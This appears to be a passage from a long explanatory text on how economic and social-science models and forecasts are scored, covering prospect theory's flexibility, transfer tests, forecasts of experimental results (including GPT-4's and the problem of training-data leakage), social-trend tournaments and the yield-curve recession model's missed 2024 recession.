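A model that can fit any data will be 100% complete and explain nothing. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure this flexibility by fitting models to invented data. For 25 of the Zurich lotteries, all with gains, they generated 1,000 random sets of certainty equivalents. They kept only sets in which every value lay between the lottery's two prizes and better lotteries had higher values. They then calculated

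restrictiveness = model's average error on the invented data / benchmark's average error on the same data

A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can fit any data, and a restrictiveness of 1 means it fits the invented data no better than the benchmark does.

Although this version of prospect theory has only three parameters, it scored 0.28, which means it removed 72% of the benchmark's error on synthetic data. The table compares this figure with completeness, the share of the removable error that each model eliminates on real data. It also includes disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than they expected, and two models of play in games.

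| Model | Restrictiveness | Error removed on invented data | Completeness on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.28 | 72% | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.47 | 53% | 27% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.99 | 1% | 44% |
| Noisy best reply to random play | 0.97 | 3% | 73% |

Disappointment aversion fits real people worse than it fits the average invented dataset, which is strong evidence against it as a model of these choices. Prospect theory does fit real people better than invented ones, but its 95% is less impressive next to 72%. The most striking result is for the last model, which has a single parameter and can fit almost none of the invented data. (The game models predict how often players choose each action, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for games.)

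How much prospect theory rules out depends on the lotteries used to test it. Its restrictiveness was 0.57 on a set of lotteries with three possible prizes and 0.83 on a set with six. A good fit to lotteries with many prizes would therefore be better evidence for the theory than another good fit to lotteries with two.

The measure can also show which parts of a theory are useful. The parameter γ, which controls how much people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, improves the fit considerably and adds little flexibility. The parameter δ, which raises or lowers all the weights, barely improves the fit but adds a lot of flexibility.

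### New people and new lotteries

Cross-validation tests a model on more answers from the same experiment, but economists usually hope their models will also work elsewhere. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this with certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. It compared expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression. A random forest repeatedly splits lotteries into groups by features such as the size of the prize, predicts the average answer in each group, and averages the predictions from many such groupings.

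When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the methods within the same group of participants, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

They then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another, for every pair of groups. To allow for some groups being harder to predict, they divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the test group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two methods transferred equally well at their best, but the random forest's largest errors were much worse.

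These ranges also serve as forecasts for a group that nobody has yet studied, but with less than 90% confidence. If a researcher has n groups, fits the model to r of them and cuts off the top and bottom 1 − τ of the ratios, the range covers the new result with a probability of at least

2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

With n = 44, r = 1 and τ = 0.95, this is about 81%. The guarantee holds only if the new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones. It is also less secure than 44 groups might suggest, because 30 of them come from a single study. But the economic models still transferred better when Andrews and colleagues treated each of the 14 papers as one unit.

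Andrews and colleagues tested whether the random forest failed because it had overfitted the quirks of one group of people. They compared the methods across the 30 groups from the single study, nearly all of which had valued the same 27 lotteries. The methods' transfer errors were almost the same. The machine-learning methods predicted about as well as the theories for new people, but predicted poorly for new lotteries.

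A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose the only training data are that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility fits this with an exponent of about 0.58. For a new lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, the fitted theory predicts a value of $10.87. A decision tree trained on that one value predicts $3 again, although nobody would accept $3 in place of at least $10. If the true value is $11, the squared error is about 0.02 for expected utility and 64 for the tree.

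Andrews and colleagues tested only two machine-learning methods, both with default settings, and the gap narrowed when they used three training groups instead of one. The result is therefore weak evidence against machine learning in general, and even weaker evidence against hybrids that start from a behavioural theory. It does show that a method's small advantage within one experiment is a poor reason to prefer it for predicting another experiment.

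### Scoring without refitting, and theory as compression

Even in the tests above, researchers first choose a theory's parameters using data from an experiment. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, argues that the parameter values economists consider plausible are part of the theory. Einsiedler draws the parameters from a distribution based on a meta-analysis of earlier estimates, rather than fitting them to the new data, and then averages the errors of the resulting predictions. A theory with a wide range of plausible parameters does badly because many of the draws predict poorly.

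On the Zurich lotteries with gains, a typical random draw of prospect theory's parameters kept 66% of the fitted version's completeness. Expected utility kept 85%, but its fitted version was much less complete. Disappointment aversion kept only 3%. With these parameter distributions, prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete, so its good fit no longer came with greater flexibility.

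Predicting the Zurich data from earlier estimates is closer to real forecasting than refitting is, since anyone who knew the literature could have made the prediction in advance. But the data have been public since 2010, so the test is clean only if the earlier estimates exclude them. Using new lotteries and new participants would avoid this problem.

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, starts from the idea that a good theory allows a shorter description of the data, as Kepler's laws did for planetary positions. The total length is

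description length = −ln L + complexity

where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. The complexity term adds up that best-fit probability over every dataset the experiment could have produced and takes the logarithm. A model that could have fitted many different datasets therefore pays a larger penalty.

Cueva compares two-parameter versions of expected utility and dual theory. In dual theory, people weight probabilities but value money in proportion to its amount. Both parameters in expected utility affect how much the same line curves, so they partly duplicate each other. In dual theory, one parameter controls the shape of the probability weights and the other controls their height. The complexity penalties are 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for dual theory, so dual theory must make the data about 26 times as probable as expected utility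 does to score better under this method.

To test the method, Cueva simulated 10,000 sets of noisy answers from each theory and recorded how often each criterion picked the theory that had generated them. When that theory was expected utility, the Schwarz criterion picked it only 48% of the time, cross-validation 68% and description length 99%. When it was dual theory, all the criteria were right about 99% of the time.

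The result is a problem for Diebold's advice to use the Schwarz criterion, which penalises these two models equally. It also shows that out-of-sample tests can favour the wrong model. Expected utility's two parameters were hard to estimate separately, which made its predictions unstable. The wrong model often predicted better, so someone who only wanted good predictions might reasonably have kept it. In real experiments, neither theory is likely to be exactly true, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to how often the method would help there.

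### Held-back answers and later outcomes

The most serious objection to this research is that it tests models on held-back laboratory answers rather than on later outcomes in the world. In cross-validation, the test answers come from the same students, lotteries and sessions as the training answers, and random splitting ensures that the two sets differ only by chance. Exchange rate models and BART forecasts were tested on later outcomes, when conditions could have changed, and changed conditions often make forecasts fail.

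Entrants in the competitions had to commit to predictions before seeing the results, which resolves the part of the objection about timing. The part about changed conditions remains, because the organisers deliberately used the same methods and the same distribution of problems in both experiments. Conditions could change more in the transfer study, but only from one experiment to another.

Policy forecasts raise a further difficulty because the periods before and after a policy change are unlikely to be interchangeable samples, a point Andrews and colleagues illustrate with BART. Their method could still work with a collection of similar cases, such as many new railways, each with a survey beforehand and a passenger count afterwards. One could measure how well models fitted to the surveys had predicted the counts, and use that record to judge a forecast for the next railway. Fudenberg and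 colleagues make a similar point about a new sales tax. Shoppers may react differently to a price rise imposed by the government than to one made by shops, and past price changes by shops cannot show whether they will.

Laboratory experimenters have advantages that economic forecasters lack. Christ had only one year in which to test Klein's revised model, whereas experimenters can collect hundreds of independent answers to the same question, estimate how much of the error is noise, and choose new questions on which the theories make different predictions. Laboratory tests can rule out a theory of how people choose between simple gambles, as they largely have for disappointment aversion, but they cannot show that prospect theory will predict what people do with their savings.

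Other researchers have found that prospect theory's probability weights help explain data on insurance and betting, but mostly by fitting choices people had already made. A stronger test would be to take parameters from laboratory studies, as Einsiedler does, and use them to publish a prediction of which policies customers will choose when an insurer changes its prices. The benchmark could be the previous year's choices.

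## Forecasts of experimental results and social trends

Social scientists run experiments on much more than gambles. They randomly assign cash grants, vaccination reminders, teacher training and voting campaigns, and some now ask people to predict the results before anyone has seen them. The forecasters are mostly academics, but researchers have also scored predictions from members of the public and a language model.

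### Why experiments are easier to score

Suppose 10,000 people chosen at random get a text message about flu vaccination, and 22% of them get the vaccine. Another 10,000 get no message, and 20% get the vaccine. The second group shows roughly what the first would have done without the message, so the effect is about 2 percentage points, and a forecast of 5 points would be about 3 points too high. A forecast of a national tax cut's effect can't be checked this way because there is no comparable group without the tax cut.

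Many experiments finish within months, whereas forecasts of effects many years out may take decades to score. Experiments on different subjects in different places are also largely separate tests, unlike forecasts of growth in twenty countries during one financial crisis.

The measured effect is an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.6 points in the example. This noise adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected squared error, so it doesn't change how they rank on expected error. But treatments within one experiment often share a control group. If that group was by chance unusually keen on vaccines, every message would look less effective than it was.

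### The Social Science Prediction Platform

Stefano DellaVigna of the University of California, Berkeley, and Eva Vivalt of the University of Toronto lead the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post short surveys about studies whose results are not yet out. In one survey, forecasters predict how prompting people to use their "head" or their "heart" changes the share who prefer a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $15. Others concern cash grants to small businesses in Iraq and tax exemptions for food in Papua New Guinea. A paid panel of forecasters helps each survey get about 50 responses.

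*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. These drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people, and 66 have results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was still quite informative because treatments with larger forecasts tended to have larger effects.

Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) notes that this last result differs from most earlier research and attributes it to overconfident individuals, whom the platform can track across studies.

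Tracking individual forecasters also helps to separate skill from luck, because chance would not make the same people accurate again in later studies. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people's accuracy was substantially correlated across studies, and they identified a group of "superforecasters".

The 34 projects without results could change these findings. Some may be slow, and others may have found no effect, leaving the researchers with little reason to write them up. Suppose forecasters predicted an average effect of 2 across all 100 projects, and the average effect was 1 in the 66 with results. If the other 34 had no effect, the true average would be 0.66, and forecasters would have overestimated by a factor of three instead of two. According to *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), about 34,000 of the forecasts were for projects with results, so the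 missing projects received slightly more forecasts each, but this doesn't show how large their effects were. Publishing a result for every project, including the abandoned ones, would be the best remedy.

### Why correlation is not accuracy

Forecasts can be both informative and badly wrong. For example, if three programmes have true effects of 1, 2 and 3, a forecaster who predicts 2, 4 and 6 ranks them correctly but predicts twice the true effect for each.

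| True effect | Forecast | Forecaster's squared error | Squared error of predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean | | 4.67 | 4.67 |

The correlation between forecasts and effects is 1, because correlation ignores the scale of the forecasts. But the squared error is the same as if every forecast had been zero.

The tie does not depend on the forecaster ranking the programmes perfectly. With f for the forecast and e for the true effect,

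mean of (f − e)² = mean of f² − 2 × mean of fe + mean of e²

The mean squared error of a forecast f of an effect e is the mean of f² − 2fe + e². If, for any given forecast, the true effect is on average half the forecast, then the mean of fe is half the mean of f². The first two terms cancel, leaving the mean of e², which is the error of predicting zero every time. Forecasts that exaggerate by a factor of two in this way therefore have the same error as predicting no effect, however noisy they are, and forecasts that exaggerate more have a larger error.

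The right measure depends on what the forecasts are for. A charity that can fund only one of the three programmes would choose correctly by following the forecasts. But a researcher who used them to plan an experiment would recruit too few participants. The number needed to detect an effect is proportional to 1/effect², so someone who expects twice the true effect will recruit a quarter of the people needed.

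DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with accurate records. In the example, halving every forecast would make them all exactly right. But a researcher can only learn how much to shrink them from earlier forecasts, and the right amount may differ from one kind of experiment to another.

### Behavioural scientists against simple rules

In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) compared the errors of very simple rules with those of 640 behavioural scientists who had made predictions in five earlier studies. Three of the studies concerned nudges, which are small changes meant to encourage a behaviour without forcing it. For these, the rule was that no nudge has any effect, which is Friedman's naive forecast for a new policy.

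In the fourth study, people earned points by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. Economists saw the average scores for people paid nothing, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points, then predicted the scores under 15 other incentives. Bowen's rule joins the three known scores with straight lines and assumes that only the expected payment matters. One version assumes that people don't value earning money for charity, and the other assumes that they value it as much as earning money for themselves. In the fifth study, psychologists gave the probability that each of 44 published findings would be reproduced when other researchers repeated the experiment.

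| What the scientists predicted | Forecasters | Scientists' error | Error of simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weekly gym visits from 53 nudges | 90 | 6.02 | 0.03 (no effect) |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from 22 text messages | 24 | 64.24 | 4.80 (no effect) |
| Percentage-point effects of nudges in 126 trials | 237 | 54.59 | 7.48 (no effect) |
| Points scored under 15 incentives | 213 | 49,884 | 49,865 (straight lines, charity ignored); 34,639 (charity counted in full) |
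| Whether 44 psychology findings would replicate | 76 | 0.31 | 0.25 (50% each time); 0.31 (no finding is true) |

The errors are mean squared errors, except in the last row, which gives Brier scores. The scientists' forecasts were clearly worse than a forecast of "no effect" on all three sets of nudges, and clearly worse than a forecast of 50% on the replications. On the incentives, the differences could be due to chance.

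The scientists expected the gym programmes to produce an average of 2.5 extra visits a week, but the programmes produced about one every six weeks. The psychologists gave the average finding a 54% chance of replicating, but the results suggest a 32% chance.

Bowen scored individual forecasts, which are usually noisier than the average of many. The estimate of the scientists' error is very imprecise in the flu study, which had only 24 of them. Averaging their forecasts would reduce the noise, but it cannot remove an overestimate that most of them share. The average overestimates were 2.32 gym visits, 2.41 vaccinations and 3.37 percentage points, so the average forecast's mean squared error can't be lower than the squares of these numbers, which are 5.4, 5.8 and 11.4. All three squares exceed the errors of the "no effect" rule.

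Shrinking the forecasts would have helped, but the right amount varied. Multiplying them by 0.47 would have given the right average for the text messages, but the multiplier needed was 0.32 for the 126 trials and 0.07 for the gym programmes. Applying the text-message correction to the gym programmes would still have left the average forecast about seven times too high.

Bowen chose the benchmarks after the results had shown that the nudges did little. The comparison would have been a stronger test if the rule had been announced beforehand, although "no effect" is such an obvious starting point that hindsight probably had little influence on the choice. Predicting no effect also can't help anyone choose between 53 gym programmes, because they all get the same forecast. By contrast, the economists' average forecast in the key-pressing study had a correlation of 0.77 with the scores, so it would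 have been a good guide to which incentives worked best.

Bowen suggests that the scientists expect too much because they mostly read published studies, and journals prefer studies that found an effect. Scientists who had run more than five trials of their own still overestimated the effects of the nudges by 2.2 percentage points. Less experienced colleagues overestimated them by more, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Bowen recommends starting from no effect, or from a one-in-three chance of replication, and adjusting from there.

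### GPT-4 as a forecaster

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues scored GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, on its predictions of 469 effects from 70 survey experiments with national US samples. They described an imaginary American to the model, showed it the material that one group in the experiment had read, and asked how that person would answer the survey. They repeated this for a range of imaginary people and for each version of the material. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers to two versions.

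An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. In the published version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once, but were similar to those for pooled expert forecasts.

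The correlations may be lower in megastudies partly because the treatments usually have the same aim, so the forecaster has to tell similar messages apart. When researchers pool effects from many different surveys, a forecaster can achieve a high correlation by recognising which surveys had larger effects.

Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. If this means that real effects averaged half of whatever the model predicted, its squared error was about the same as that of predicting no effect. Halving the predictions would then remove 72% of the error (the square of the 0.85 correlation between predictions and effects), assuming that both average zero. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that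 their errors were partly different.

### What a language model may already have read

A language model is not forecasting if its training text reported the outcome. This is a serious problem because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, which may include the results. Suppose someone asks a model trained on text up to 2023 to forecast, as of January 2020, the US unemployment rate in April 2020. The rate had been about 3.5% and few economists expected it to change much, but it rose to nearly 15%. If the model answers 15%, it is probably recalling the pandemic. Telling it to ignore everything after January does not remove the pandemic from what it learned, and the user cannot check whether its answer still relied on that information.

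Even if the model has not memorised the number, training on text about the pandemic would be enough to push its forecast towards a sharp rise. A model can therefore do well in a backtest, which scores it on past events, even if it could not have predicted any of those events at the time. Scoring the 1989 version of the index of leading indicators on a recession in 1974 raises a similar problem, but a researcher can at least find the older version of the index. An earlier version of a language model exists only if someone trained one on earlier text and kept it.

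Survey data raise the same issue. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested several language models on data from 125 countries. The researchers did not hold back any countries because they reasoned that the models needed no training data for the task. That reasoning works only if the survey's results were not already in the models' training data, and the researchers did add several checks for memorisation to their original plan. One of the models, a version of Anthropic's Claude, was no longer available when they ran a follow-up test, so they used a newer one. Replacing a model can contaminate a test, since newer models have usually been trained on later text.

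Hewitt and colleagues addressed the problem by separately analyzing unpublished experiments that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For these the correlation was 0.90. The *Nature* paper likewise found that correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by the training data cutoff. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just reciting results, but weaker evidence that memory gave no help with the published studies, because the two groups contain different experiments and a correlation depends on how widely the effects vary.

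Using reports of similar experiments to make predictions is legitimate, since human experts do it too. The cleanest test would record a model's predictions while the experiments are still in progress, as the Social Science Prediction Platform does for people.

### Social trends outside the laboratory

Experiments measure the effect of one change while everything else stays the same for both groups. Forecasting how a whole society will change is harder than forecasting an experiment's result because nothing is held fixed. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments of such forecasts, held during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

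The forecasts covered twelve monthly measures for the United States, including life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings on social media, support for each party, political polarisation, and bias against Black and Asian Americans. Each team received monthly data from January 2017 to March 2020 and could use any method. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 sets of forecasts for the twelve months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams had six more months of data and made 546 sets for the six months from November. The organisers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public for the first tournament.

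To compare measures with different units, the organisers divided each team's average error by the typical monthly change in the past data:

scaled error = average absolute forecast error / average absolute change from one month to the next

If a measure usually moves by 0.1 a month and a team misses by 0.3 on average, the team's scaled error is 3. In the first tournament, the teams' average scaled error was above 1 for nine of the twelve measures. These scores make the forecasts look worse than they were, because the errors are divided by the usual one-month change, while the forecasts ran up to twelve months ahead. If monthly changes were independent and of similar size, a no-change forecast would have an average scaled error of about 2.4 over a year, and nobody could do much better.

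A fairer comparison is with naive forecasts for the same months. The organisers used three: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the social scientists clearly beat all three on only one measure, how far people openly associate careers with men. In the second, they did so on five, all measures of racial or gender bias, but on polarisation their error was about twice that of the straight-line trend.

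Beating all three rules is a demanding standard, since nobody knows in advance which will do best. When the organisers compared the scientists with the average of the three rules, the scientists did better on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. But a straight line had a smaller error than the five best teams about half the time.

Members of the public did about as well as the scientists overall. The scientists were more accurate on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two measures of gender bias, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction.

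About two-fifths of the forecasts relied on theory or intuition alone. These were less accurate than forecasts that used past data, and in the first tournament they were not significantly better than the public's. Leaving out the data did not help on any measure. Among the statistical models, simpler ones did better. Teams that had published research on a topic were somewhat more accurate, which contrasts with the platform's finding that field expertise did not help. However, publications explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

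The tournaments collected 905 sets of forecasts but tested them against far fewer independent outcomes. All twelve measures come from one country during one pandemic, and several are closely related, such as support for each of the two parties. An unusual year also favours some methods by luck. Many measures moved sharply in the first six months and then drifted back towards their old levels, so forecasts that started from the latest data did worse for May to October than for the following six months. Only one of the first tournament's top forecasters was among the winners of the second. The results are reasonable evidence that social scientists could not foresee the pandemic's effects on these measures, but weaker evidence of how well they would forecast in a calmer decade.

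### What a forecaster's score says about a theory

People forecast by combining theory with data, guesswork and a sense of how often things work. A good score therefore reflects the whole combination, as it did for Klein's forecasts, but here there are no written equations to test separately.

The platform's results suggest that much forecasting skill depends little on any particular theory. If the same people forecast accurately across unrelated studies, and experts in the field have no advantage, the good forecasters probably share general habits such as expecting small effects. Someone with those habits could predict the result of a voting experiment well while holding a mistaken theory of voting. GPT-4's accuracy can't support a theory either, because its predictions don't come with one. Its predictions could still serve as a benchmark, as flexible algorithms do when researchers measure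 a theory's completeness.

A forecast can also score badly without refuting the theory behind it. In the key-pressing study, one condition delayed the payment by two weeks. Economists expected the delay to lower key-pressing scores by 71 points, but they fell by 25. The economists' error of 46 points was larger than the 25-point error of Bowen's straight-line rule, which assumes that delay makes no difference. Yet scores did fall, as theories of impatience predict. The economists overestimated the size of the fall, perhaps because they had read too many studies with large effects.

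As with prospect theory, researchers could run a stronger test by publishing a prediction in advance, here using a degree of impatience estimated in earlier studies. For the social trends, they would also need a measure close to what the theory describes. The tournament estimated life satisfaction from the words people used on Twitter, so a theory of well-being could have correctly predicted how Americans felt but not the tournament's estimate.

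## The yield curve and the US recession that did not come

Researchers who study recessions have to wait for the next one, because they can't run another experiment as they could with gambles or text messages. In Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025), Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov count only twelve US recessions since the Second World War. The best-known model for predicting them uses only the gap between two interest rates. In 2023 it put the chance of a recession in May 2024 at 71%, and no recession came.

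### What an inverted yield curve means

A yield curve plots the interest rates on government bonds against the time until the government repays them. The curve usually slopes upwards, because lenders want a higher rate for ten years than for three months. Economists measure the slope by the term spread, here the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate. When the spread is negative, they call the curve inverted.

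The ten-year rate is roughly the average short-term rate investors expect over that period, plus a premium for tying up their money. Suppose the three-month rate is 5%, and investors expect it to stay there for a year and then average 3% for nine years. The ten-year average is 3.2%. With a premium of 0.5 points, the ten-year rate is 3.7% and the spread is −1.3 points.

Investors may expect lower rates because they expect a recession, when the Federal Reserve normally cuts rates. High short-term rates also make borrowing expensive, which can help cause a recession. But investors may expect lower rates only because they expect inflation to fall, and then an inversion doesn't necessarily mean a recession is coming.

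Estrella (2005) reports in *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator* that an inversion had preceded every US recession since 1960. The one apparent false signal came before 1967, when credit tightened and industrial production fell markedly, but the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates US recessions, did not declare a recession. Twice in the 1990s the spread fell close to zero but stayed positive, at 0.42 and 0.12 percentage points, and the economy kept growing. Estrella notes that theory suggests a lower spread should mean weaker growth, but no theory clearly explains why a spread below zero in particular should precede a recession.

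### The New York Fed's formula

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a monthly probability based on the spread:

P(recession in twelve months) = Φ(−0.5333 − 0.6330 × spread)

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a number and so turns any number into a probability. Economists call a model that uses Φ this way a probit model. The coefficients come from data for January 1959 to December 2009.

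The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) gives a spread of 0.7822 for July 2026. The number in brackets is then −0.5333 − 0.4951 = −1.0284, and Φ(−1.0284) is 0.152, which matches the published probability of about 15% for a recession in July 2027. With a spread of −1.7, the number in brackets is 0.5428 and the probability is 71%.

The same fall in the spread raises the probability of recession more when the spread is near zero than when it is large. A fall from 3 points to 2.5 raises it from 0.8% to 1.7%, while a fall from 0.5 points to zero raises it from 20% to 30%. The probability doesn't reach 50% until the spread is −0.84 points, so a recession can be less likely than not even when the curve is inverted.

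A severe recession can begin even when a model has given only a modest probability of one. The blog post *NY Fed Model* (2010) reports that the model's recession probability peaked at about 35% to 40% for October 2007 to April 2008. The worst recession since the 1930s began in December 2007.

### The forecasts for 2024

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly in 2022 to bring down inflation, and the yield curve inverted late that year. The financial news site Benzinga reported that the New York Fed's recession probability, based on the spread in May 2023, had reached 70.85%, the highest since 1982. That forecast was for May 2024.

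Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, fitted a similar model to data from 1986 on and posted the results on the blog Econbrowser. The model gave a probability of 86% for the same month, or 89% when Chinn left out the pandemic and the years after it. Refitting the model to other years changed the probability by at least 15 points.

Crump and Gospodinov measured this kind of uncertainty by reshuffling past interest rates and growth into 999 alternative histories and re-estimating the model on each. Their April 2025 estimate of the chance that a recession would start within a year was 51%, and the middle 68% of the estimates fell between 39% and 64%. A version that also used recent changes in the short-term rate gave 75%. The range is wide partly because the data include so few recessions.

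No recession came in 2024, and none had arrived by June 2026, according to Angry Bear's *Rethinking the long leading indicators* (2026). The NBER dates recessions in hindsight. It announced only in December 2008 that one had started a year earlier, so a defender of the model can claim for some time that the recession is late or unrecognised. When a reader asked Chinn how long one could keep claiming this, he allowed six months either side of the twelve-month target, in Econbrowser's *The Recession Call Revisited* (November 2024). The forecast could never fail without some limit, but it would have been better to announce the limit when the forecast was issued.

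### Twenty-four forecasts and one event

For simplicity, suppose the model gave a 60% probability of recession for each of 24 months. Its Brier score is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a month in recession and 0 otherwise. The benchmark is the base rate, the share of months the United States spent in recession, which was about 12% from 1959 to 2022 by the NBER's dates.

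| What happened in the 24 months | Model (60% each month) | Base rate (12% each month) | Coin flip (50% each month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recession | 0.36 | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| Recession in 12 of the months | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Without a recession, the model's score is 25 times as bad as the base rate's. If half of the months had been in recession, the model would have won comfortably. (A base rate of 15%, the share of months in recession during the period used to fit the model, would have scored 0.023 instead of 0.014, which changes nothing.)

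One recession can reverse the ranking because the 24 outcomes are not independent, and their effective sample size is roughly one. The spread moves slowly, so the forecasts resemble each other, and the economy rarely switches in and out of recession from month to month.

Treating the months as independent would make the evidence look far too strong. A month without a recession had a probability of 88% under the base rate and 40% under the model, a ratio of 2.2. Multiplying 24 such ratios together favours the base rate by about 165 million to one. For May 2024 alone, the model gave a 71% chance of recession, so the ratio is 0.88/0.29, or about three to one in favour of the base rate. A recession that month would have favoured the model by about six to one. The absence of a recession is therefore only modest evidence against the model, since events given a perfectly calibrated 71% chance fail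 to happen 29% of the time.

### A benchmark that is too easy

In *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, Mufan Chen of the University of Wisconsin tested recession models for the United States and seven other countries. The models used data through 2021, and Chen scored their forecasts from 2022 to early 2026. A forecast of 50% every month would score 0.25, and Chen suggests that a model with a lower score contains useful information.

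But recessions are rare, and anyone who knows that can beat 0.25 without a model. If 12% of months are in recession, forecasting 12% every month scores 0.106, and forecasting 0% every month scores 0.12. A model that scores 0.15 passes Chen's test, although it does worse than both of these constant forecasts. In a period with no recession, even a forecast of 49% every month passes, with a score of 0.24.

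When no recession occurs, the Brier score is the average of the squared probabilities, so anything that lowers the probabilities improves the score. Chen found that adding a measure of debt burdens improved the US forecasts, but any variable that lowered the US probabilities after 2022 would have done the same.

Professional forecasters are a harder benchmark. In 2009 Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams reported that a probit model using the yield spread predicted recessions better than the Survey of Professional Forecasters. In *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, Croushore and Marsten (2014) found that this held up when they added the 2007–09 recession, changed the sample dates or used other versions of the output data. In *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, Coe and Vahey (2025) extended the test to the end of 2023 and found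 that the spread still did relatively well at the survey's longer horizons. Because their test ends before May 2024, the month with the 71% forecast, it leaves out most of the false alarm.

### Adding the debt service ratio

Chinn listed the possible explanations in Econbrowser's *A Contrarian View on Recession Probabilities* (2024). The old relationship might have changed (a structural break), the model might have been the wrong one, the recession might still be coming, or the model might have been right and the economy lucky.

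Chinn and Laurent Ferrara have since argued that the model lacked a variable. Their paper *Missing Recessions* (2026) adds the debt service ratio, the share of income that households and firms need for debt payments. High interest rates should do more damage when this share is large. Chinn summarises the paper in Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026).

Chinn and Ferrara measure fit by the pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a constant probability and rises towards 1 as the fit improves. With the spread alone, the pseudo-R² was 0.33 before 2020 and 0.26 on the full sample. Adding the debt service ratio raised it to 0.57 and removed the false alarm for 2024.

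They also tried separating out the premium in long-term rates, which made little difference. Adding the expected change in unemployment and using the Federal Reserve's policy rate as the short-term rate brought the 2024 recession probability below 40%, but this version missed the 2008–09 recession.

This may be accommodation, the adjusting of a model to an outcome already known. In *Why has the inverted yield curve failed?*, the blogger New Deal democrat (2024) responded to an earlier version of Chinn's argument by warning about "just so" indicators that fit the past but have neither an economic justification nor a testable prediction. There is good reason to worry, because Chinn's US data since the mid-1980s contain four recessions, one of them caused by a pandemic, and a model with a constant, the spread, the short-term rate and the debt service ratio has four coefficients. The pseudo-R²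 also measures fit to data the modeller already has. Pike and Vazquez-Grande (2019), in *Out-of-Sample Performance of Recession Probability Models*, point out that economists usually judge recession models by in-sample fit, although policymakers have to decide in real time.

Earlier research supported Chinn and Ferrara's choice of variable, the debt service ratio. In *The financial cycle and recession risk*, Borio, Drehmann and Xia (2018) had found that measures of the financial cycle, the slow build-up and unwinding of credit, tended to predict recessions better than the term spread did across many countries. They explained this in *Predicting recessions* (2019) by arguing that financial booms and busts have replaced inflation as the usual cause of recessions since the mid-1980s. Chinn and Ferrara (2024) included the debt service ratio in *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial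 Variables* in January 2024, before anyone knew how the year would end. When they fit the new model only to data from before 2020, it detects the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09 and does not signal one for 2024.

This defence is strong on the choice of variable but weaker on the exact model. In September 2023, Econbrowser's *The Debt-Service Ratio and Estimated Recession Probability* (2023) gave these probabilities of a recession in March 2024:

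| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Spread and short-term rate | 68% |
| Spread, foreign spread and debt service ratio | 41% |
| Debt service ratio alone | about 0% |

Later that month, Chinn estimated one more quarter of debt data and added an index of financial conditions. In Econbrowser's *Recession Forecasts with and without Debt Service Ratio* (2023), the recession probability from this fuller model rose from 45% to 65%, while the simple model's rose from 68% to 79%. So a forecaster who relied on the fuller model in late 2023 would still have expected a recession. By November 2024, Chinn was showing a version fitted to pre-pandemic data that used the spread, the short-term rate and the debt service ratio. It gave a zero probability of recession up to December 2024.

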